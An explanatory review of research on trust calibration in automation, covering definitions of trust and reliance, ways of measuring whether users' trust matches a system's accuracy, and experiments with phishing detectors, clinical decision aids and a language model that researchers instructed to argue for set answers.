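# Trust calibration in human-automation interaction: how confidence and accuracy information affect trust and reliance

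## What trust in automation is and what it means to calibrate it

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in an automated system to what the system can do. The idea developed in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, and many early experiments involved operators of simulated industrial plants. Researchers have since applied it to cockpits, cars, security software and decision aids built on machine learning.

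Suppose someone follows a link in an email to what looks like their bank's website, and a detection tool in the browser warns that it is a phishing site, a fake built to steal passwords. The user can leave, or dismiss the warning and log in, but they have no quick way to check the site. If they leave and the warning is false, a bill may go unpaid, and if they log in and it is true, a thief may empty the account. The user decides partly based on how good they believe the tool is, but whether they choose well also depends partly on its actual performance. Trust calibration concerns how closely the user's belief matches that performance.

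### Trust, reliance and capability

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, call this the most widely adopted definition. Both conditions hold for the person at the fake bank, who does not know whether the warning is correct and will be worse off if they guess wrong.

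Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever the user's attitude. The most widely cited definition of trust when Lee and See wrote, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and other authors define trust as the resulting behaviour. Lee and See object that these definitions mix the effect of trust with the effects of everything else that shapes behaviour. They borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs inform attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour as circumstances allow. In this model trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and workload, time pressure, effort and self-confidence affect whether one leads to the other. A user in a hurry may trust the phishing tool and still click past its warning. Another may doubt the tool and leave the site anyway, because leaving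 is easy. An experimenter who recorded only clicks would misjudge how much each user trusts the tool.

Capability is how well the system performs the task under the conditions in which people use it. Bad weather or poor maintenance can degrade a machine that did well in testing, and a phishing detector that did well on last year's fakes can do badly on this year's.

### Three bases of trust

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three bases, which Lee and Moray identified in 1992. Performance is what the system does, including how reliable and predictable it is and how well it has achieved the user's goals. Process is how the system works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the user is applying it as they intended. For the phishing tool, performance would be how often it classifies websites correctly, process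 might be comparing web addresses with a list of known fakes, and purpose is protecting the person browsing.

An accuracy figure, a tally of past results and a confidence score for one website all describe what the system does, so they bear mainly on the performance basis. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, a survey of 96 papers, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) likewise class displays of confidence and reliability as performance-oriented, because they leave out how the system reached its decision, and explanations as process-oriented. However, Lee and See point out that people infer process from performance, so a user who sees the tool catch one fake after another may conclude that its method is sound. But a better accuracy figure will not reassure a user who suspects the vendor of selling browsing data, because that worry is about purpose.

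The sorting is also not fully settled. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, put consistency of behaviour under process, while Lee and See count reliability and predictability as performance. The evidence that performance matters most is also thin. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found that operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. FORRT's replication atlas, which tracks attempts to repeat published studies, lists one attempt to replicate this work, by Jieun Lee and colleagues in 2021, and classes it as failed because the new data did not show the original patterns.

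### From Muir to Lee and See

Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace this line of research to Muir's 1987 model for calibrating users' trust in decision aids. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, credit Muir with the strict version of calibrated trust, in which trust exactly matches the system's objective capabilities and actual performance.

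Lee and Moray (1994) kept the idea of a correspondence between trust and capability and added a second attitude, operators' confidence in their own manual skill. Lee's (1992) dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, describes experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurization plant and chose between automatic and manual control. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and individual biases explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in their use of three automatic controllers. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust tended to choose manual control, while those with low self-confidence tended to choose automatic control.

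Calibrated trust does not always lead to good decisions. A person can judge the machine correctly and still rely on it too little because they overrate themselves. Lee and See cite an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993) in which the automation reproduced the participants' own behaviour and so performed as well as they did. The participants still had more confidence in themselves than in the automation.

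Bauhs and Cooke also reported in 1994 that information about an expert system helped users calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Mehrotra and colleagues note that this early work defined trust calibration as a relation between *reliance* and reliability. Whether an experiment counts as a success can therefore depend on the definition. The information mostly failed under this one but partly succeeded under Lee and Moray's, which concerns the attitude of trust.

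Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to monitor the automation poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and false alarms are a common cause. They also use "abuse" for the decision of designers and managers to automate a function without regard for the people who must work with it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and which drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit.

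Lee and See tied these failures of reliance to failures of trust. Trust that exceeds the system's capability (overtrust) can lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it (undertrust, which they call distrust) can lead to disuse. They also argued that matching the overall level of trust to capability is too coarse a standard, and added two further properties.

Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Resolution is poor if a user trusts a detector that is right 95% of the time barely more than one that is right 60% of the time. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. If a tool recognises fake banks well and fake pharmacies badly, a user with a single level of trust that matches its average accuracy will trust it too little on banks and too much on pharmacies. Walker and colleagues make this point about drivers, whose trust may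 fit the situations they have met but be badly wrong for a new one.

### Trust in phishing detectors

Phishing has its own literature. In *Trust calibration of automated security IT artifacts*, Yan Chen, Zahedi, Abbasi and Dobolyi (2021) extended the concept of trust calibration from plant control to tools that ordinary people use at home. A different group, Jing Chen, Mishler and Hu, published an experiment the same year on ways of communicating a system's reliability.

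Wischnewski and colleagues' survey of trust calibration included only studies that assessed users' trust, defined or manipulated the system's ability, and compared the two. According to the survey, Yan Chen and colleagues varied the accuracy of the detector and recorded both users' self-reports and their behavior. With 865 participants, theirs was the largest laboratory study in the survey, where the average was 72.

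Wischnewski and colleagues cite this study among those in which users distinguished systems of high and low reliability and found the more reliable ones more trustworthy. This is evidence of resolution, but it does not show that the users' trust was calibrated, since a user can rank two detectors correctly and still overtrust both.

Participants also saw the tool as less trustworthy when the consequences of an error were more severe, and calibration appeared to differ between online pharmacies and online banks. The severity result is hard to reconcile with the strict concept of calibration, because trust fell as the stakes rose even though higher stakes do not make a detector less capable. Vulnerability is arguably part of the definition of trust, and a cautious user could reasonably demand more of a tool when an error would be ruinous, but this seems a better reason to change reliance than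 to change one's opinion of the tool. The effect may also not be general. Wischnewski and colleagues contrast it with an experiment by Yin and colleagues, who found no effect of stakes on trust.

Schuetz, Steelman and Syler (2022), in *It's not just about accuracy*, also studied anti-phishing tools. Walton College's summary of the research, *Phishing for Billions*, reports that 97% of users relied only partly on programs described to them as 100% accurate. This may be undertrust, but a program described as perfectly accurate isn't necessarily so, and users may have doubted the claim because of their past experience with software.

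### Two meanings of "calibration", and accuracy against confidence

So far "calibration" has described a relation between a person's attitude and a system. In forecasting and machine learning the same word describes a relation between a system's probability estimates and results. Many systems attach a confidence score to each output, which is the system's own estimate of the probability that this output is correct. The scores are calibrated if they match what happens, so that outputs given 80% confidence turn out right 80% of the time. No user enters into this definition. (There is at least one more usage in the phishing literature: Li, Wang and Rao (2016), in *An Examination of the Calibration and Resolution Skills in Phishing Email Detection*, apply the word to people's own skill at detecting phishing emails.)

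Either kind of calibration can exist without the other. A user may undertrust a detector by ignoring all its scores, even though they are perfectly calibrated. Another detector may report 99% confidence when it is right 80% of the time, but a user who has learned to discount its scores may trust it about as much as its accuracy warrants.

Accuracy and confidence are also easy to confuse, because both usually appear as percentages. Accuracy is the share of many outputs that were correct, while confidence is an estimate of how likely one output is to be correct. False alarms can make the two differ widely. Suppose 10 of 1,000 websites are fake, and a detector catches 9 of them but wrongly flags 50 of the 990 genuine sites. It has classified 949 sites correctly, an accuracy of about 95%, but only 9 of its 59 warnings, about 15%, are right. A user who has heard "95% accurate" and now faces a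 warning still doesn't know how likely that warning is to be right.

Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to designers setting the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Users then stop heeding the alarms. Calibrated confidence scores for the 59 warnings would average about 15%. They would be even more useful if they also had discrimination, meaning that they separated correct outputs from incorrect ones, with high scores for the 9 real fakes and low scores for most of the other 50. A score of 15% on every warning would be calibrated but would not help the user choose among them.

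### Why more trust is not the aim

Lee and See's advice to designers begins with "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Suppose that a user working alone judges 85% of websites correctly, and that a tool is right on 95% of banking sites and 60% of pharmacy sites. With equal numbers of each, a user who always accepts the tool's verdict will be right 77.5% of the time, which is worse than working alone. A user who accepts it on banking sites and relies on their own judgement on pharmacy sites will be right 90% of the time, which is better than either the user or the tool alone. Increasing the user's trust in the tool on all sites would therefore tend to improve their accuracy on banking sites but reduce it on pharmacy sites.

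Designers can also raise trust in ways unrelated to a system's capability. Lee and See review studies in which cool colours, a balanced layout or a formal photograph of an author made websites and articles seem more trustworthy. Wischnewski and colleagues call trust unwarranted when it comes from a system's reputation or human-like manner, because such cues raise trust in an unreliable system as much as in a reliable one.

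Calibration is a limited goal, because a user who rightly distrusts a bad phishing detector is still exposed to phishing and needs a better detector. But it is a stricter standard for judging the information shown to users than many researchers apply. Walker and colleagues complain that some still aim for maximum trust whatever the technology. When Wischnewski and colleagues looked for calibration experiments in medicine, only two papers qualified, in part because many others had tried to increase trust without regard to what the system could do. Those experiments may show that trust rose, but without a measure of the system's capability, nobody can tell whether it should have.

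## How researchers measure whether trust matches capability

To measure trust calibration, researchers measure the user's trust and the system's capability, then compare the two. They usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used one in 2000. People rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system", from 1 to 7.

The trust score describes only the user. If someone who uses a phishing detector averages 5, even a researcher who knows how often the detector is right cannot tell whether that score is too high, because a 5 does not correspond to any particular accuracy. Wischnewski and colleagues note that researchers cannot simply subtract capability from trust, because the two lie on different scales and neither is directly observable.

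Questionnaires can still detect differences between systems. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people two videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI performed well in one video and failed in the other, where the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian or the chatbot claimed that the sky was brown. Good or bad performance accounted for 45% of the variance in trust scores. However, the answers did not fit the single scale from distrust to trust that Jian and colleagues had proposed. A model that treated trust and distrust as separate attitudes fitted better, though it still missed one of the study's main thresholds for a good fit. Researchers who average all 12 answers into one trust score may therefore be combining measures of two different attitudes.

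Another shortcut is to ask people whether their own trust is calibrated. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, each of whom answered about one AI system they had used. People who trusted their system more were more likely to say that their trust matched its performance (a standardised coefficient of 0.63), and those who said so reported relying on it more (0.60). But Rehman did not measure the systems' performance or record which systems people had in mind, and warns that perceived calibration may differ from actual calibration.

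The strong link between calibration and trust is a reason for doubt. A person who rightly distrusts a bad system is well calibrated, so there is no general reason for calibration to rise with trust. Rehman suggests that people who trust a system may feel confident in that trust even when it is excessive.

### Comparing estimated with actual accuracy

A simple remedy is to ask about trust in the units of capability. The researcher asks users what percentage of the system's outputs they think are correct, and subtracts the true figure:

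calibration error = estimated accuracy − actual accuracy

A user who guesses 90% for a detector that is right 80% of the time has an error of +10 points, which suggests overtrust. A guess of 65% gives −15 points, which suggests undertrust. (A model's "expected calibration error" is something else, a comparison of its own confidence scores with its results.)

If half the users overestimate a system's accuracy by 20 points and the other half underestimate it by 20 points, the mean error is zero although everyone is wrong, so it helps to average the sizes of the errors as well. Researchers must also decide which accuracy to compare the estimates with. A detector that was right 80% of the time in testing may be right on only 14 of the 20 websites a participant sees, and a participant who then says 70% has described their own experience correctly. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial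 Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) uses a similar comparison in its theory, which defines trust by how close the reliability a person expects is to the reliability they experience.

An accuracy estimate also covers only the performance basis of trust, and leaves out process and purpose.

Many calibration experiments don't compare people's trust with the system's capability. The most common approach in the 96 papers that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed was to give some people a more reliable system and others a less reliable one, then test whether the first group trusted theirs more. Like the phishing study by Yan Chen and colleagues, such experiments can show that users tell the systems apart, but not whether they overtrust or undertrust either one.

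Other researchers correlated trust with reliability. This comes closer to measuring calibration, but a correlation doesn't reflect the overall level of trust. If three detectors are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time and a user guesses 80%, 90% and 100%, the correlation is perfect even though the user overestimates every detector by 20 points. Merritt and colleagues measured how much trust changes when reliability changes. They acknowledged a related problem with this measure, since people whose trust changes a great deal may be overreacting.

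A third group, of 18 papers, compared users' behaviour with an ideal. In an experiment by Jensen and colleagues, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could work out how many images it was best to delegate. In one condition, delegating 18 images counted as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust. Wischnewski and colleagues caution that participants may also delegate just to save effort.

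### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Researchers who study reliance often count how frequently people end up with the system's answer. Two common measures are:

agreement fraction = decisions that match the system's output ÷ all decisions

switch fraction = decisions changed to match the system's output ÷ decisions on which the user at first disagreed

Suppose a user judges 100 websites, then sees the detector's verdicts and may change their answers. They agree with the detector on 70 sites from the start and switch to its verdict on 12 of the other 30, so the agreement fraction is 82% and the switch fraction is 40%. The agreement fraction overstates the user's reliance because it counts the 70 sites they had already judged the same way. The switch fraction excludes those sites, but it requires a first answer, and a browser warning usually appears before the user has judged anything.

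When people answer on a numerical scale, researchers can also measure how far they move:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a doctor first puts the chance that a lesion is malignant at 70%, then moves to 80% after seeing a system's estimate of 83%. The doctor has moved 10 of the 13 percentage points toward the system's estimate, so the weight of advice is 10/13, or about 0.77. A doctor who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1.

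None of these measures reflects whether the system was right. A user with a switch fraction of 40% may have switched only at sites where the system was right, or only at sites where it was wrong.

### Two users who accept 80% of recommendations

Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations on yes-or-no questions, and 80 of them are right. User A accepts 64 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones, while User B accepts 76 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. Both users accept 80% of the recommendations, the same as the system's accuracy, so both seem perfectly matched to it when judged by their overall rate of reliance.

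But A accepts 80% of the right recommendations and also 80% of the wrong ones, so whether a recommendation is right makes no difference to what A does. B accepts 95% of the right ones and only 20% of the wrong ones. Researchers can express this difference with d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of right recommendations accepted) − z(share of wrong recommendations accepted)

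Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 95% becomes 1.64 and 20% becomes −0.84. User A's d′ is 0.84 − 0.84 = 0, and user B's is 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.5.

On yes-or-no questions, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer. A therefore gets 68 answers right (64 correct recommendations accepted plus 4 wrong ones rejected), and B gets 92 (76 plus 16). A would have gotten 80 right by accepting everything. Accepting recommendations at a rate that matches the system's average accuracy is not enough, and it can lower the user's score if the user can't tell which ones to reject. Knowing the average is not enough either, because both users might estimate the system's accuracy at exactly 80%, a calibration error of zero, and A would still be unable to tell good recommendations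 from bad ones.

A high d′ does not guarantee good decisions either, because it does not measure how willing the user is to accept recommendations in general. A very cautious user who accepts half of the right recommendations and fewer than one in a hundred of the wrong ones also has a d′ of about 2.5, but gets only about 60 answers right. Researchers therefore need to report both acceptance rates along with d′.

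Carter and colleagues measured trust calibration with d′. In their study, 93 students (after exclusions) classified ships in a periscope simulator with help from a system that was right half the time. For some students, the system used a questioning tone only when it was wrong. Their d′ averaged 4.54, compared with 2.06 for students who heard a monotone and 2.16 for those who heard a tone that varied at random. The questioning tone was a far more dependable signal than any real system could offer, so the size of the gain has little bearing on practice.

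The students also filled in a trust questionnaire. Their scores correlated only 0.36 with d′ across the whole group, and about zero among those who heard the random tone. An experimenter with only these scores would have learned little about who was using the system well.

### Relative reliance and the dermatologists

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that look only at cases where the advice conflicts with the user's first answer and one of the two is right:

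relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to the right advice ÷ cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept ÷ cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) applied both to 223 dermatologists. Each doctor rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign", then saw a simulated AI's advice and could move the slider. The researchers told the doctors that the AI was 80% accurate, and it was right on 19 of the 24 images.

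When the doctors' first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the advice in 139 of 1,384 cases, a RAIR of 10.0%. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases, an RSR of 85.6%. Küper and colleagues conclude that the doctors relied heavily on themselves and too little on the AI.

A high RSR doesn't by itself show skill at spotting bad advice, because a doctor who ignored the AI completely would have an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of 0%. If a doctor switched in 10% of conflicts regardless of whether the advice was right, RAIR would be 10% and RSR 90%. The two add up to 100% for anyone who switches without regard to the quality of the advice, and the total is higher the better a user tells good advice from bad. The dermatologists' total is 95.6%, so by these measures they showed no ability to make that distinction. They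 gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 14.4% of cases (82 of 569), somewhat more often than they gave up a wrong answer for right advice.

Weight of advice suggests the opposite. The doctors moved slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice, which Küper and colleagues take as evidence that they could tell the two apart to some extent. Both results can be true because weight of advice counts every movement of the slider, while RAIR and RSR count only moves across a cut-off. The cut-offs were also strict, since the researchers counted answers of 61 or more as malignant, 40 or less as benign, and anything in between as wrong. A doctor who moved from 65 to 58 on a malignant lesion therefore went from right to wrong, while one who moved from 20 to 55 got no credit for following good advice most of the way. The RAIR of 10% probably understates how much the advice influenced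 the doctors.

The doctors also reported how much they trusted the system. Those with more trust had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, so they followed more of both the right and the wrong advice. This would be expected if trust makes people more willing to accept advice in general without helping them judge it.

### Disagreement over what counts as over-reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and finds three competing views of what it is. In the traditional view, used in 10 of the studies, a user relies appropriately if they end up right, and over-relies if they end up wrong after wrong advice. The appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, used in another 10, counts only cases where the advice conflicts with the user's first answer. The remaining two studies used the dominance view, which judges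 reliance by whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision.

The dermatologists' answers show how much this matters. The table combines their results with Raees and Papangelis's labels for the first two views.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases | Traditional view | Appropriateness view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 | Over-reliance | Not counted |
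| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 | Under-reliance | Not counted |
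| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 | Appropriate | Not counted |

In the traditional view, the doctors over-relied in 625 of the 1,115 cases with wrong advice, or 56%. In the appropriateness view, the count was 82 of 569 cases, or 14%. Raees and Papangelis also list a formula that divides the same 82 cases by all 1,953 initial disagreements, which gives 4%. The traditional figure is hard to defend as a measure of reliance, because in 543 of the 625 cases the doctor was already wrong before seeing any advice. But the appropriateness view also has a weakness, because neither RAIR nor RSR would detect a doctor who begins wrong and becomes more certain of the mistake after seeing wrong advice.

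Choices like these make results hard to compare. Of the 22 studies, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance, 10 RAIR, nine RSR and eight under-reliance. Some researchers use several measures together, which lets them see where the measures disagree. Rechkemmer and Yin, for example, used four measures of trust in one experiment. Raees and Papangelis call for standard definitions. They also point out that nearly all of these measures depend on there being a fixed right answer, which much generative AI output does not have.

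Studies also differ in how they measure trust itself. Wischnewski and colleagues found 16 studies that used the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues, while others used various other scales or a single question written for the study. Wischnewski and colleagues advise researchers to avoid relative measures and to define overtrust and undertrust before collecting data, for example with a pre-test.

### Comparing users with the best use of the same information

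All of the counts in the table measure reliance by its outcome. Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this definition lacks a sound statistical basis. Their benchmark is instead the performance of a rational user who has the same information as the real one, knows how often each piece of information goes with a right or a wrong recommendation, and always chooses the action with the best expected result.

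Suppose the 100 recommendations from the earlier example are a phishing detector's verdicts on 80 banking sites and 20 pharmacy sites. The detector is right on 76 of the banking sites and 4 of the pharmacy sites, and the user can see only which kind of site each one is. The best policy is to accept every verdict on a banking site and reject every verdict on a pharmacy site, which gives 76 + 16 = 92 right answers. If user B followed this policy, B accepted 4 wrong verdicts and rejected 4 right ones. These are eight cases of inappropriate reliance when judged by outcomes, but they are not failures when judged against the benchmark, because nobody with the same information could have done better.

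Guo and colleagues also separate two reasons for falling short of the benchmark: following the AI too often or too rarely, and failing to distinguish the cases in which to follow it. User A, with 68 right answers, is 24 short. A accepts the AI's verdicts exactly as often as the ideal user does, so the whole loss comes from accepting the wrong ones. A third user, who accepts everything, gets 80 right and is 12 short. Nobody who accepts everything could get more than 80, so this loss comes entirely from relying too often. The two problems need different remedies. A needs help telling the cases apart, which a general warning to rely less would not provide.

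The approach can also be used to judge the dermatologists as a group. They were right in 64% of cases before the advice and 65% after it. A doctor who always copied the AI would have been right in 79%, and a rational user can choose to do that, so the benchmark is at least 79%. Part of the 14-point gap arises because mid-scale answers were scored as wrong.

The benchmark depends on how the researcher weights errors and what information the researcher assumes the user has. Counting right answers treats all errors as equal, but a missed melanoma is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy, and a doctor who overrides the AI to avoid missing one may be making a sensible choice that somewhat reduces accuracy. Specifying the user's information is easy for a made-up detector with two kinds of website. But an experienced dermatologist may notice features of a lesion that no researcher has listed, and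 a benchmark that omits them will be too low.

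## What users learn by watching a system succeed and fail

Users can learn about a system by using it, even if they never see an accuracy figure or a confidence score. If they find out whether an output was right, they revise their estimate of how good the system is. Any display of performance information has to improve on what people already learn this way.

Users don't always find out whether a system was right. If a phishing detector flags a website and the user leaves, they will probably never know whether the site was fake. Learning should be easiest when the right answer appears after every use, but it is slow even then.

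### How much one success or failure changes trust

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured trust after every use of an automated aid. Their 75 participants studied 150 pictures, then completed 40 trials of picking which of two images they had seen before. On each trial they chose an image, saw the aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was right, and therefore whether the aid had been right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and participants knew only that it was imperfect.

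| First choice | Aid | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Each failure lowered trust roughly three times as much as each success raised it. Lee and Moray saw a similar pattern in their simulated pasteurization plant in 1992, but with only two faults in 50 trials, whereas the least reliable aid in the new experiment failed 12 times in 40.

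Researchers often call this a negativity bias, but an ideal learner would also react more strongly to the failures of a mostly reliable aid, because they are more surprising. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, give a standard formula for how such a learner revises an estimate of accuracy:

new estimate = (S × starting estimate + successes) ÷ (S + successes + failures)

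S is the number of past results that the starting estimate counts as. If S is 10 and the learner starts at 80%, one success raises the estimate to 9/11, or about 82%, and one failure lowers it to 8/11, or about 73%. The failure changes the estimate about four times as much as the success does. Trust ratings are not estimates of accuracy, so the comparison is loose, but reacting more strongly to failures than to successes is not in itself a mistake.

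Other differences in the table are harder to justify. When the participant's first choice was right and the aid was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant switched to the aid's answer but by 3.7 if they ignored it, even though the aid had made the same error. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how things turned out. Trust also rose more after a correct recommendation when the participant's first choice had been wrong (1.9 points) than when it had been right (1.2 points). That would make sense if people were rating how much the aid helped them, but it is a poor way to judge the aid's accuracy.

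These small changes accumulated, and after 40 trials average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. The aid's overall reliability did not affect how strongly people reacted to each result, but a less reliable aid gave them more failures to react to. *Do I Trust a Machine?* (Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues) reports that users of a simulated quality-monitoring system perceived its accuracy correctly and adjusted their trust to it. A related publication, Yu (2019), found that users' trust started at different levels but approximated the system's accuracy after a series of interactions.

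### Beliefs that move too little

Another way to study this learning is to ask people how accurate they think a system is. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), by the same three researchers as *The Belief Update Gate*, did this with 240 people who worked with a simulated AI assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. The assistant's accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. After each of 10 trials per task, participants learned whether the assistant had been right and estimated its future accuracy. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but on average only about half as far as the formula prescribes.

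In their later analysis of the same data, Biswas and colleagues show that this average combines two kinds of response. People left their estimate unchanged after 67.3% of trials. When they did change it, the change was close to the formula's on average. That closeness is partly due to how the trials were selected, because counting only trials with some movement leaves out the weakest responses. An unchanged estimate also doesn't prove that the person learned nothing, since they may have been rounding or tired of moving the slider.

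Still, people's estimates of the AI's accuracy remained poor. Among those who changed their estimate at least once, the average error was 30.5 points at the start of a task and 21.1 points at the end. Those who never changed it stayed 29.5 points off. The researchers compared each person's estimates with the AI's accuracy in the trials that person saw, so an unlucky run of results cannot explain the errors. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate imperfect automation, and suggests that they expect machines to be flawless and so give each error a lot of weight.

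People also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next one 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would start afresh, but this seems too strict, because some carry-over is sensible if systems that are good at one task tend to be good at others. But a user who has watched a phishing detector do well on banks may expect too much of it on pharmacies and be slow to correct the mistake.

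### When users don't find out who was right

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when users never see the right answers. Students answered 30 questions about science, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four discussions, it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student's initial answer.

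In one experiment, students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% of them ended up with the model's answer if it had been right all four times before, 80% if its record was mixed, and 61% if it had been wrong every time. In a second experiment, without feedback, the model's record made no detectable difference (90%, 88% and 89%).

In these experiments, each student had been unsure about the fifth question, which may have made persuasion easy. For a third experiment, with 420 students, Jones and colleagues chose the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and had the model argue for the wrong answer. They also randomly assigned whether students received feedback. With feedback, 67% of students gave up their correct answer if the model had always been right before, and 21% did if it had always been wrong. Without feedback,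 the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The 67% shows a limit of learning from a track record, even when feedback is perfect. Students could not tell from the model's good record that it was wrong this time.

Without feedback, people still noticed some errors. In the first two experiments, when the model disagreed with students on the first question, which was one they felt sure about, they accepted its answer 84% of the time if it was true and 57% if it was false. But their doubts about particular answers did not make them rely less on the model later. Few real assistants are wrong four times in a row, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often people are misled in practice. The extreme design is still useful for testing learning, because without feedback students did not act on even the difference between an adviser that was always right and one that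 was always wrong.

One way to learn without feedback is to use one's own judgement as the yardstick. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) models a learner who simply assumes that an adviser is right whenever the two agree. How well this works depends on the learner's own skill. On questions with two possible answers, if the user is right with probability u, the system is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, then

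share of agreement = u × a + (1 − u) × (1 − a)

The users who most need help learn the least about a system's accuracy from how often they agree with it. A user who is right 90% of the time will agree with a 95% accurate system on 86% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 58%, so the two are easy to tell apart. For a user who is right 60% of the time, the figures are 59% and 52%. A user who is guessing will agree with every system half the time. The students were in this last position because the researchers had picked questions so that each student's first answers were right half the time.

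### When the system gets better or worse

Real systems also change, through software updates or because conditions shift. Three sets of experiments from Dalhousie University in Canada examined how people respond. Participants received advice from an automated aid as they judged whether an image contained more blue or orange squares, which were split 51 to 49. They did six blocks of 50 trials. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

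Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) gave no feedback and found that trust fell in both groups, including the one whose aid was improving. That aid started at 50% accuracy on a two-way choice, which is no better than guessing, so people may have dismissed it early. In a follow-up, they started the aid at 70%, and trust rose as it improved.

In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) also gave no feedback, but they asked people for their own answer before showing the advice, which let them measure reliance as the switch fraction. Among the 80 people they analysed, reliance followed the aid's reliability, rising in one group and falling in the other. The effect was weak. The two trends differed significantly from each other, but neither was significant on its own. Reported trust did not differ between the groups or change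 over time.

Oddly, reliance follows the aid's reliability even though trust does not, but this may not mean that anyone noticed the aid changing. The switch fraction covers only disagreements, and when the aid is always right, the person is wrong in all of them. When the aid is right half the time and the person is right 70% of the time, the person is right in 70% of disagreements. People probably feel less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so they would switch more often with a better aid even if their opinion of it never changed.

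In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) had 80 people do the same 300 trials, but showed them the true answer after each one. Trust stayed level in both groups, although the researchers had expected it to follow reliability. People who began with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout.

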